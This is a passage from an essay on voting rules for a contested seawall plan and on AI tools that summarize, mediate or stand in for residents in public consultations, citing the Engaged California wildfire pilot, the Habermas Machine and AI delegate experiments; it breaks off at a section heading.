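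So an advisor may achieve more by improving the compromise than by choosing the best rule. If both groups rated the low wall equally, any rating above 5.5 would give it the highest total. In Naiwan, flap gates and higher ground made a wall acceptable to people who had first wanted none.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* that the veto core can also leave only an option that nobody approves of, even when almost everyone approves of almost every option. They therefore propose also asking people which options they find acceptable. In their preferred version, a minority's power to block options depends on how many people approve of those options, and an option needs majority approval to pass. It is possible that no option passes, which in a planning process would mean drafting new ones.

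Protecting minorities can leave the town as a whole worse off. Researchers study this by treating households and options as points in a space, where an option is worse for a household the farther away it is. A rule that uses only rankings can't measure these distances, so it sometimes picks an option whose total distance from all households is well above the lowest possible. No such rule can guarantee a total below three times the lowest unless it uses chance. For the proportional veto core, the worst case with m options is 2m − 1 times the lowest total, which is 5 times with three options and 11 times with six. *k-Approval Veto* (Kızılkaya and Kempe, 2025) therefore proposes a family of rules that give up some minority protection for a better worst case. All these figures are worst-case limits and don't estimate what usually happens.

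Adding up ratings assumes that one household's 10 means as much as another's. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person feels isn't enough to avoid the difficulties Arrow found in combining preferences, unless those strengths can be compared between people. The worst-off rule needs comparisons too, since it treats a 0 from someone who would lose her livelihood the same as a 0 from someone who would lose a view.

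An advisor can at least report how much the result depends on how the households' points are compared. Let a point from one of the 45 households be worth k points from one of the 55. If people dislike the low wall, it never has the highest total; the high wall does when k is below 1.22, and relocation does when k is above 1.22. If people like the low wall, it has the highest total for every k between about 0.35 and 3.26. A council could be fairly confident in that last result without settling how to compare one person's feelings with another's, but it shouldn't put much trust in a result that a 22% change in k would reverse.

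Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the 55 households would honestly rate the low wall 8 but report 4. Its total falls to 535, so the high wall wins with 550. The 45 could respond by raising their rating of the low wall to 10, bringing its total to 670, and the 55 could then lower theirs to 0. If both groups exaggerate fully, the high wall wins, as it does under majority rule. The worst-off rule is even more fragile, because a single household can turn the low wall's win into a three-way tie by rating it 0.

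Voters can also manipulate the veto core. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a voter who expects the surviving option she likes least to win can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking, and that a computer can efficiently find a misreport that works. An advisor should therefore ask for ratings while it is looking for better options, when an honest answer helps the household that gives it, and be wary of using ratings to pick the winner.

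### Who writes the menu

Under the veto core, a minority's power depends on how many options are on the menu. If there are m equally weighted options and everyone in a group ranks the same one last, they all prefer the other (m − 1)/m of the menu to it. The group can block that option only if it makes up more than 1/m of the town.

| Options on the menu | Households out of 100 needed to block their shared last choice |
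|---|---|
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 6 | 17 |
| 10 | 11 |

A united 20% therefore can't block any plan when there are five to choose from, but can block the one it likes least when there are six. An official could weaken such a group by offering fewer plans.

Adding near-copies of an option can be just as effective. Suppose the prefecture adds another version of the high wall that differs only in where the stairs are, and everyone ranks it just below the original. The 55 households now prefer half of the four options to the low wall, which is more than the 0.45 they need to block it. The other 45 prefer half of the options to the original high wall, but they need more than 0.55, so they can no longer block it. The original high wall is now the only option that no group can block, although nobody has changed their mind.

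Supporters of relocation could use the same trick. If they added two more versions of relocation instead, the original version would be the only option left, even though 55 households prefer either wall to it.

This kind of padding doesn't change the result under majority rule, because the high wall still beats every other option one on one. But leaving an option out can distort the result under any rule. If the high wall and relocation are the only options, the veto core picks the high wall too. In Koizumi, nobody tested a lower wall with separate protection for the hospital, so no rule could have chosen it.

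One remedy is to give the options different weights, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. If the two versions of the high wall share the weight of one option, the low wall survives again. But the choice of weights can also change the result. If each option's weight is its share of first choices, the low wall has a weight of 0 and the high wall wins. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the weights, so the town would need to agree on them before using the rule.

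Planners can also draw up options from what people say they care about. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines interviews about stakeholders' priorities with a computer model that searches for suitable plans. The stakeholders gave widely different weight to economic performance, the environment and security of supply. A model like this might find a plan that no official had thought of, but someone still has to choose the goals the plan should meet.

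A council that uses the veto core should decide which plans count as variants of the same plan before anyone ranks them, and residents should be able to add plans of their own. The advisor can then rerun the rule with each plan removed in turn and publish any change in the result.

### Majorities that go round in circles

The high wall won a clear majority in the invented town, but there may be no such winner when people divide into three groups. Suppose the 100 households rank the options like this instead:

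| Households | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | High wall | Low wall | Relocation |
| 33 | Low wall | Relocation | High wall |
| 32 | Relocation | High wall | Low wall |

The 32 households might think that a low wall spoils the shore without making anyone safer. In that case, the high wall beats the low wall by 67 to 33, the low wall beats relocation by 68 to 32, and relocation beats the high wall by 65 to 35. Whichever option the town chooses, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

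If the council holds two votes in a row, whoever sets the order can determine the result. If the town first chooses between the two walls, the high wall wins and then loses to relocation. If it starts with the low wall and relocation, the low wall wins and then loses to the high wall. An AI advisor that proposes a convenient order for the votes could decide the outcome by accident. It should first check whether the preferences form a cycle like this and tell the council if they do.

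Cycles don't arise when people judge the options along a single scale. Suppose everyone has a favourite wall height and likes other heights less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, beats every other option.

In the Shibitachi poll, the prefecture's 9.9-metre wall came first with 35% and the 5-metre wall second with 20%. The poll didn't ask for full rankings, but if respondents preferred heights closer to their own favourite, the 23% who wanted an even lower wall or none would have sided with the 5-metre wall against the prefecture's, and it would have won by 43 to 35. It would also have beaten each of the lower options by at least 55 to 23. On that assumption, an advisor that compared the heights in pairs would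 have recommended 5 metres, while one that reported only the most popular answer would have called the prefecture's wall the winner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to a single scale. This would help a town avoid cycles, but not necessarily help a minority. In the original town of 55 and 45, preferences already fit a scale of wall height, and the high wall wins because the median household wants it.

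Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such problems. He looked for a way to turn individual rankings into a ranking for the whole group that would meet five conditions:

1. It works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. There is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
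5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem (1951) states that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails the second, as the cycle shows.

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, fails the fifth. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the original town gives the high wall 110 points, the low wall 100 and relocation 90. If 11 of the 45 households move the low wall above relocation, the low wall rises to 111 points and wins. The group's ranking of the two walls has reversed, even though nobody has changed their mind about which wall is better. The 11 households might also have changed their rankings just to stop the high wall. When critics raised the problem of such insincere rankings, Borda is said to have answered that his method was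 for honest people.

The theorem applies to rules that have to work for every possible set of rankings and use no other information about people's preferences, so a town can escape it by relaxing either requirement. A town can still consider facts other than preferences, such as whether the hospital would flood. The theorem doesn't imply that every vote ends in a cycle or that all rules are equally bad, and it doesn't justify some writers' conclusion that the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

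For example, people could grade each option on a shared scale, and the town could choose the one with the highest median grade. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. However, people have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade, or a similar impossibility result applies. Even when it meets Arrow's conditions, the method can give the 45 households in the minority their last choice every time. Even if people like the low wall, its median grade is 8 and the high wall's is 10.

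### Letting AI write the options

The rules so far choose from a fixed list of options. In generative social choice, the options are also written as part of the process, usually by a language model. For instance, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), by Blair and Larson, builds a group statement piece by piece, either to represent groups in proportion or to protect whoever is worst off. Other researchers look for a set of statements that together represent different groups, but a town that can build only one wall needs a single answer.

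Chooi and colleagues ask what it would mean for such an answer to be common ground. Their main comparison is with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements from people's opinions and uses the Schulze rule to choose among them. They call this rule majoritarian because any option that beats every other one on one must win, however narrow the majority and however much everyone else dislikes it. The rule would pick the high wall in the invented town.

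The Schulze rule has the advantage that exact copies of an option don't affect the result, but Chooi and colleagues think this can backfire. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Schulze rule. Under their version of the veto core, the minority could block it because the other 99 statements are better for them. They add that the Schulze rule's protection covers only exact copies, not similar options.

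Their method for finding common ground is simple:

1. A language model drafts a large number of statements.
2. The system picks a person at random, asks which of the remaining statements she likes least, and deletes it.
3. It repeats this with new random picks until one statement is left.

If the pool held only the town's three options and two households were drawn at random, the low wall would be left about half the time, the high wall 30% of the time and relocation 20%. A larger pool makes the result much more reliable. With 100 drafts of each plan, the 55 households would remove all the relocation drafts and the 45 households all the high-wall drafts, so the last draft left would almost certainly be a low wall.

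Chooi and colleagues prove that the method very probably finds a statement in the core or close to it, and that the number of drafts and questions it needs doesn't grow with the population. "Close" raises the share of possible statements that a group has to prefer from more than 1 − t to more than 1 − t + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. But with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% certainty, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts and almost as many questions. No resident could pick the worst of several thousand statements. The method can instead have people compare two statements at a time, but this takes far more questions, so a large pool would probably require AI stand-ins to answer for people.

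Much smaller samples worked well in simulations by Chooi and colleagues. For each of six political topics, a language model wrote 100 statements from the viewpoints of invented Americans, then ranked the statements as each of 100 such people would. The voting rules were given only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. For each rule, the researchers measured the smallest tolerance at which the chosen statement would count as common ground for all 100 people, so a lower value is better.

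On abortion, a rule that picks from the veto core needed an average tolerance of less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the Borda count and 1.1 for the Schulze rule. Choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings needed 8.7, which was worse than the 6.1 for picking at random. The voting rules ranked in the same order on real preference data from other settings.

The Schulze rule was more than ten times worse than the veto rule but still came very close to common ground. The objection to it is therefore stronger as a claim about what the rule guarantees than about what usually happens. But a town with two blocs and three options is a harder case. The high wall would need a tolerance of 11.7 percentage points there, about ten times the Schulze rule's average on abortion. A set of 100 different statements probably includes many moderate ones that a majority can choose,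 whereas a short menu may offer only one compromise.

Language models were less reliable when they wrote the common-ground statement themselves. They did well with a politically mixed group. But with a group of conservatives, a model told only that the topic was abortion needed a tolerance of 27.8 points, compared with 17.5 for a random statement and 0.1 for the veto rule. Giving the model descriptions of the people reduced its figure to 10.7. Chooi and colleagues had expected such a failure because developers train these models to suit the general population.

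A fishing district like Koizumi may also differ from the general population. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that most research applying social choice to AI combines people's preferences before a model's release, which can't capture the views of a district the advisor works with later. An advisor can use a model to draft compromises, but local people should rank them. The simulations can't show how well this would work, since a model simulated all the voters and the statements were about national politics rather than something like a seawall that people would have to live behind.

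### The case for majority rule

Supporters of majority rule argue from equality. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* discusses May's theorem, under which only majority rule meets four conditions for a group's choice between two options, including treating all voters alike and both options alike. Dasgupta and Maskin extend the argument to choices among more than two options. They show that if any rule can resist strategic voting, respect unanimity, treat people and options equally, ignore irrelevant options and always reach a decision, that rule is majority rule.

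These results are a weaker argument against the veto core than they may appear. With two options, the veto core agrees with majority rule, because a group needs more than half the votes to block either one. With three or more, the two rules can differ, but the veto core still treats all people alike and all equally weighted options alike. However, it is vulnerable to strategic voting and to irrelevant options, which is a real weakness when officials can add filler options.

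Saunders (2010) argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that equality doesn't require majority rule. He describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides. Everyone has the same chance of determining the outcome, but the majority doesn't always win. In the invented town, the high wall would have a 55% chance and relocation 45%. Lottery voting is attractive when a town makes many decisions, because a group that always loses under majority rule would sometimes win. It is less attractive for a single decision about a seawall, because one side would still get its last choice, and the low wall would have no chance even if everyone rated it highly.

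Majority rule is also more decisive. Ianovski and Kondratev find that if many voters rank the options at random, about half of the options remain in the veto core on average. Real preferences aren't random, but a council may well need another rule to choose among the remaining options. Chooi and colleagues suggest the Borda count, which would bring back some opportunities for strategic voting.

Another argument for majority rule is that it doesn't favour the status quo. If the town required a two-thirds majority, none of the three plans would pass, and families would stay in temporary housing. Such rules also protect powerful minorities as readily as weak ones, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023). McGann (2002) argues in *The tyranny of the super majority* that majority rule protects minorities. A minority that suffers under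 an existing plan needs to win over only enough people to form a majority, and a higher threshold would make that harder.

This is a good reason not to require a supermajority for reconstruction plans. It counts less against the veto core, which always leaves at least one option and gives no special status to doing nothing. But like a supermajority rule, the veto core gives powerful minorities the same blocking power as weak ones. If the 45 households were wealthy owners of holiday homes, they could block the high wall as easily as 45 fishing families could.

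In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) favour a few strong protections for minorities and otherwise want majorities to govern. For a seawall, this would mean protecting people against serious harms, such as losing their livelihood, and then letting the majority decide. The veto core would still be useful as a warning. If the majority's preferred plan falls outside it, the advisor should tell the council which group ranks most of the available plans above that one, ask those households how strongly they object, and look for a better compromise before the vote.

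If the majority rates the best compromise only 3 and the minority rates it 2, the majority has a good claim to its high wall, as long as the wall doesn't impose serious losses on the others. If they rate it 8 and 7, choosing the high wall instead would raise the rating by two points for each of the 55 households and lower it by seven for each of the other 45. The council should decide before anyone votes whether such a difference can override the majority, because once people know the town is split 55 to 45, they also know which rule favors them.

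## How AI systems now summarize, mediate and speak for residents

Every aggregation rule, including the proportional veto core, needs rankings or ratings, but residents rarely supply them in a usable form. They write comments, speak at meetings or don't take part, and someone has to turn this into information a council can use. AI systems can now summarize what residents said, mediate by drafting a statement they might accept, or answer on behalf of those who are absent.

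Summarizing residents' views, mediating between residents and speaking for them are easy to confuse, but each fails in a different way. Suppose a fisher writes to the town that a solid wall would end her business. A summary of the comments fails if it leaves out her objection. An AI mediator might propose a wall with a harbour gate, and it fails if she and her neighbours wouldn't accept that. An AI that speaks for her has to predict her objection before she makes it, and it fails if she would have said something else.

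### Summarizing: from 1,289 comments to five priorities

California used AI to summarize residents' views after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, which hit Altadena and Pacific Palisades hardest. The state had planned to launch Engaged California, an online platform for public discussion, with a debate on social media rules for young people. A few weeks before the launch, officials switched the topic to fire recovery, according to Zócalo Public Square's *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool*, a column by an unpaid adviser to the project.

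From March to mid-May 2025, fire survivors rated the importance of ten topics and wrote 1,289 comments. State staff asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to find themes in them. They tried different prompts and concentrated on the answers that came up often however they had put the question, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*. Leaders from policy, disaster relief and community groups then used generative AI to turn the comments into 19 policy options. Participants discussed these online and cast 3,977 votes on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. The five options at the top became the action plan, with these scores in Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*:

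| Option | Average support |
|---|---|
| Bury power lines and stop equipment from starting fires | 92% |
| Improve the water supply for firefighting | 87% |
| Strengthen emergency communications | 86% |
| Compile a catalogue of financial support | 82% |
| Provide staff to guide people through building permits | 82% |

"Increased housing density and expedited permits" came last of the 19.

Trying several prompts protects a summary against themes that appear only because of how staff worded one of them, but the summary can still miss rare views. A point that three people made may appear in one of the model's answers and not in the next. Anyone can check for such gaps because the state published the comments for download with Engaged California's *Agenda setting for LA wildfires recovery*. A planning advisor could also search the comments a second time for points that few people raised but that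 would matter a great deal to them.

### What a ranking by agreement leaves out

Before the vote, staff had listed questions that divided residents. Some wanted duplexes and triplexes on land zoned for single houses, while others thought a high fire zone couldn't take more people. Some wanted to keep natural gas, and others called new gas pipes a waste in a city that was supposed to go all-electric by 2035. One resident proposed buying out homeowners and returning unsafe land to wilderness. Residents also disagreed about whether to rebuild quickly or more safely, and about who should pay to repair and improve utilities. Staff wrote that residents would discuss these harder issues in the deliberation phase.

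The five priorities settle none of them. Burying power lines scored 92%, but the option didn't include the cost or who would pay it. People voted on density and faster permits as a single option, and help with permits was one of the most popular ideas. That option's low score therefore doesn't show whether people opposed the density, the permit changes or the combination.

Ranking by agreement favours options from which nobody obviously loses, such as the catalogue of financial support, which helps people find aid without deciding who gets it first. But people can also agree on who should come first, if asked. In February 2025 a Berkeley institute polled 5,184 registered voters across Los Angeles County (Bartholomew, 2025, *Survey suggests swap more urban density for restrictions on wildfire zones*). The most popular proposal, with 84% support, was to give priority to displaced families on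 low and middle incomes (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *Most Angelenos back tougher building codes, restrictions on homebuilding in wildfire zones*). As that headline indicates, most county voters also wanted limits on building in fire zones. Those limits would mainly restrict people who live or own land there, and survivors might well have answered the poll differently.

An average can also hide a split. A score of 82% could mean that everyone placed themselves at 82, or that 82 people in 100 gave full support and the other 18 were strongly opposed. The headline figures don't distinguish these cases, but readers can tell them apart using the state's published charts, which show a dot for each vote.

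It is harder to find out who took part. The state invited more than 3,000 people, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, and more than 900 joined. They were unpaid adult volunteers, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Each option received about 209 votes on average, from fewer than a quarter of the participants.

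None of these totals shows how many participants were tenants. Before the fire, tenants made up more than a fifth of Altadena's households, and nearly 70% of them had lived there since 2010, according to the UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute's *Rebuilding for Whom*. *Altadena renters lag in LA wildfire rebuild, study finds* (Dillon, 2026) reports that a year after the fire, nobody had taken any step to rebuild nearly three-quarters of the 1,500 affected rental units. Officials listed rental aid among their responses because renters had asked not to be left out. But none of the five priorities is about rental housing, and help with building permits mainly serves people who own land.

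Weinberg (2025) assessed the pilot for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*. Weinberg praises officials for hearing from survivors quickly, finds that people stayed civil on a painful subject, and credits the AI tools with tying recommendations to what residents had written. Short written exchanges made sense for people who were displaced and traumatized, in Weinberg's view, but are generally not enough to resolve hard trade-offs. Weinberg recommends a more representative mix of participants, longer discussions with skilled facilitators, stipends, and reports that show people how officials used their input.

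Carnegie was a partner in the project, and Weinberg later wrote a favourable newspaper article about it with Marino, the director of the state office that runs it. They count "more than 900 people" on the platform. The evaluation was therefore not independent, but a supporter has little reason to invent reservations about the project.

Ranking by agreement therefore set aside most of the divisive questions. That is a sensible way to choose work that can start at once, and survivors of a fire may not want a long argument about zoning. It is less useful to a council deciding on a seawall, because the council needs advice on exactly the questions that divide residents. After the first phase, the state team wrote in the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Listening first* that it didn't want consensus for its own sake, though the program's instructions told participants they would reach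 one. A planning advisor could publish two lists from the same votes, one of the options with the highest support and one of the options on which people were furthest apart, with each side's reasons.

### Mediating: how the Habermas Machine works

A mediator proposes something that nobody in the group may have said yet. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. The proportions of human and machine work are easy to misjudge, so the steps matter. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe them:

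1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, using the Schulze rule, and returns the top statements. The participants then rank these themselves.
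5. Participants write critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, holds another simulated election, and the group votes again.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The researchers examined each part of the system and found that the simulated election, which predicts and counts participants' rankings, did more than the drafting to produce statements people endorsed. The prediction model was small and already dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model of the time because the researchers had trained it on rankings by real participants.

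*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the 2024 evaluations, and that over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, and the human mediators were people playing the role. The system was also faster, taking seconds rather than minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the results held up in a sample that matched the population of the United Kingdom.

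The researchers also measured how closely each statement matched the views of the majority and the minority in a group. The first statements reflected both sides roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more weight than its numbers alone would. In a group of five split four to one, the dissenter would have more than a fifth of the influence on the final wording.

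This could help a fisher whose four tablemates want a solid wall. But the system gives extra weight to people who disagree, regardless of what they stand to lose, so a hotel owner who dislikes the look of the wall would gain as much from writing a critique as the fisher would. The measurement also covers only the wording of a statement, so a text could mention the harbour in every paragraph and still leave it closed.

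Participants in these experiments never met, so they could write what they thought without worrying about their neighbours. That might have encouraged the Kesennuma residents who kept quiet at meetings to give their views. However, a group that never meets has fewer chances to build trust, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may be hard to carry out without trust.

Before relying on such a mediator, a coastal town in Japan would need to test it on its own residents. People over 65 were under-represented in the 2024 system's training data, and they make up much of the population in places like Ogatsu. Tessler and colleagues also warn that language models may predict less accurately for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. If the model misinterprets a resident's dialect, it counts the wrong ranking as that person's vote, and nobody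 in the group would notice. One remedy they suggest is to show participants their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes.

### Whether a mediator should aim for agreement

Zaghouani summarizes several critics who think the whole approach distorts deliberation. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that a system built to maximize agreement turns deliberation from a process into a product. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimize, which data to train on and how to count already involves a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such tools take the politics out of political questions. On this view, even unanimous endorsement wouldn't show that a discussion had gone well, because people also need to see how a statement used their words and be able to contest it.

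Tessler and colleagues reply to critics that "common ground" includes what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, not only what they deeply believe. A mediator could therefore write down where a group agrees and where it disagrees, which would prepare it for a vote or a negotiation. They add that the machine's statements are proposals that people should remain free to reject.

The reply describes a better mediator than the system tested in 2024, which wrote statements of shared belief and chose among them by predicting how strongly people would endorse each one. The system could be set up to map disagreements instead, but the experiments don't show how well it would do this, or whether people would endorse an accurate account of their disagreement as readily as a pleasant statement of what they share.

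Two later experiments give the critics some support. In one, AI agents representing simulated Americans wrote rules for governing groups of AI systems. Across 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible round, and the people they represented were readily satisfied. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) found persistent disagreement only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among competing priorities.

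In the other experiment, *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning a set of opinions into a single statement. Two language models rated how well each statement represented the people behind the opinions and how ready it was to act on, with readiness running from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The most representative method, an election among statements that agents had written, scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for readiness. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated its statement much less representative than an ordinary AI summary, while the other rated it much more representative. The experiment covered ten discussions and had no human judges, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain, but vague statements did tend to be rated more representative.

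Everyone in the invented bay could endorse a promise to protect lives while keeping the town's ties to the sea. But that promise is compatible with all three walls, from 5 to 11 metres high, so agreeing to it wouldn't settle which one to build. A planning advisor that mediates should therefore work on a text that specifies a height, a line on the map and a cost. It should also begin with the disagreements, as the roundtable in Uranohama did.

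Tessler and colleagues worry that one statement for thousands of people would be bland, and suggest finding common ground in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

The seating plan would then matter a great deal. Suppose 100 of the residents fish for a living, and organizers seat one at each table. If each table's statement leaves out its one fisher's objection, the fishers' position is lost after the first stage. If the fishers instead fill ten tables in one cluster, their position reaches the last stage as one of ten. An advisor should try both arrangements and report any difference in the results.

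### Simulated residents

Some planning prototypes don't consult residents. In *Intelli-Planner*, Yong, Wang and Sun (2026) tested a program that keeps a neighbourhood's existing housing and decides what to build on the other plots. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, plays the residents, the developers and the government, and grades the plan's schools, parks and other land uses from "excellent" to "poor". These grades produce a satisfaction score, which is one of five equally weighted parts of the plan's overall score. In a Beijing neighbourhood, the satisfaction score rose from 0.51 for the existing layout to 0.74 for the program's plan.

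GPT-3.5 also set the targets for the plan and suggested what to build where, so the score partly measures whether the model rates its own advice highly. Yong and colleagues found that the grades were more stable when the model chose among four words than when it gave a number. But stable grades can still be wrong, and the researchers report no comparison with what people wanted in the three test sites, Beijing, Chicago and Madrid.

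In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) simulated a referendum instead. They combined three levels each of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee into 27 policies, and had AI agents vote on them for communities in Chicago and Houston. The agents' preferences broadly matched those in a conventional travel model, but the agents were more averse to taxes. Agents running on GPT-4o voted more decisively than those running on Claude 3.5. The GPT-4o agents also chose lower taxes and higher driver fees in Houston than in Chicago.

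Real voters might dislike taxes too, so the agents could be closer to public opinion than the travel model is, or further from it. Only a comparison with real votes could show which. Using one agent for a whole community also produces a single answer, which hides splits like the one in Okawa over the ruined school.

Three papers give reasons to expect larger errors for small groups. In Chooi and colleagues' simulations, a model wrote poor common-ground statements for a group of conservatives. Tessler and colleagues note that a model trained on similar people may be less accurate for everyone else. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings during a debate. But none of these studies compares a model's answers with those of a small real community, so they can't show how inaccurate a simulation of a fishing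 village would be.

Simulated residents may still help planners prepare for meetings. A planner could ask a model to object to the plan as a tenant, a fisher or someone in a wheelchair, and might discover an issue the plan doesn't cover. The planner would still have to ask real residents about it, and shouldn't report the model's objections as theirs.

### Agents that speak for a real person

An AI delegate represents one person, who tells it what she thinks. Habermolt, the public website that Low and colleagues studied, uses such delegates. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those for which it judges it has enough information, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed statements. Users can also send it to a particular discussion, and it interviews them on that topic first. By May 2026 the site had hosted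 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Agents that worked from their notes alone wrote similar opinions. Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each discussion on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the difference between the two averages may be partly chance, but it suggests that a model fills gaps in its information about a person with its default answers.

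An evacuee's AI agent might use her job, her children's ages and her views on local taxes to write a sensible paragraph about seawalls that doesn't express her own opinion. It should ask her about the seawall before it speaks for her.

Anthis and colleagues tested how people feel about sending an AI agent to a discussion in their place. Each of 746 Americans completed three exercises on dividing a budget for AI safety. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and then joined the discussion for them. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. On a fairness questionnaire, participants rated sending an agent about as highly as taking part.

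Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote that it got "steamrolled". The study is weaker evidence about town meetings, because everyone else in the discussion was an AI agent. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare sending an agent with talking to other humans, opinions were evenly split. People changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and by 13.9 when they sent an agent. The difference is small, but residents who never hear their neighbours' reasons have less chance to reconsider.

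How people instruct their agents also affects who gets their way. In 5,947 discussions among simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific figures or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least. If a town let residents bring their own agents, those who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it would gain at the expense of others. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. A town could reduce these advantages by giving every resident the same model, a fixed number of words and a random place in the speaking order, but Anthis and colleagues haven't tested whether such limits work.

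### The right to correct a stand-in

A delegate, unlike a simulated resident, speaks for a particular person. It can misquote her, but she can read what it said and change it. If she does read it, a council has some reason to treat its answer as evidence of what she thinks.

On Habermolt, users can edit their AI agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. It also emails them each week about the agent's recent action that is most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes changes its later opinions but not its earlier ones, so users have more to correct if their agent has already submitted many opinions.

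A town should count a stand-in's answer only once the resident has confirmed it, and report the rest as missing. If it treated unedited opinions as approved, it would take silence for consent, as officials did at Nagatsura. Waiting for confirmation gives up much of the scale that makes stand-ins attractive, but the council would know whom it had heard from. Low and colleagues also suggest asking people who edit an answer whether the agent got them wrong or they have changed their mind. If the agent was wrong, the advisor should fix its notes. If the person changed their mind, the edit is new information about the town. Nobody can confirm or correct an answer given for people who aren't born yet, so stand-ins for them need a different justification.

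### Comments that no resident wrote

A construction company could use a language model to send the town 300 differently worded letters in favour of a wall, while an evacuee could use the same model to write one clear letter about her own house. The town should count her letter and not the company's 300, even though they may read much the same.

Small consultations are easy to flood with fake comments. The California pilot received 1,289 comments in its first phase. Adding 300 fake ones would have made them nearly a fifth of the total, and they could have formed a theme of their own. Votes are just as vulnerable. If an option averages 82% over 209 votes, 20 fake votes expressing the strongest opposition would lower the average to about 75%. Trying different prompts wouldn't help, because the fake comments would be in the input every time.

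Detecting machine-written text is an unreliable defence. Zaghouani cites research in which deliberate attacks defeated systems for identifying who or what wrote a text. Even a perfect detector would reject the evacuee's letter. Tessler and colleagues warn that real people can also try to shift the result by submitting opinions they don't hold. They call for research on spotting insincere input and on designs that reward honesty. Zaghouani proposes testing a system with deliberate attacks before using it, and keeping a record that links each clause of a summary to the comments behind it. These ideas come from researchers who build deliberation tools, and planning offices would still have to try them out.

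A town trying to keep out fake residents would do better to check who is commenting than how the comments are written. It could send each household a code to enter with its comment, and keep the names separate from anything it publishes. The codes would mostly keep out real residents unless tenants and evacuees missing from the town's lists had another way to get one, for example through the office that runs temporary housing.

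The town should also treat arguments differently from counts of support. Only confirmed residents should count towards a figure such as "60% of households want a gate". But if an anonymous letter, written by a machine or not, points out that the drawings show the wall 22 centimetres too high, the town should check the drawings.

### Can each group recognize its own position?

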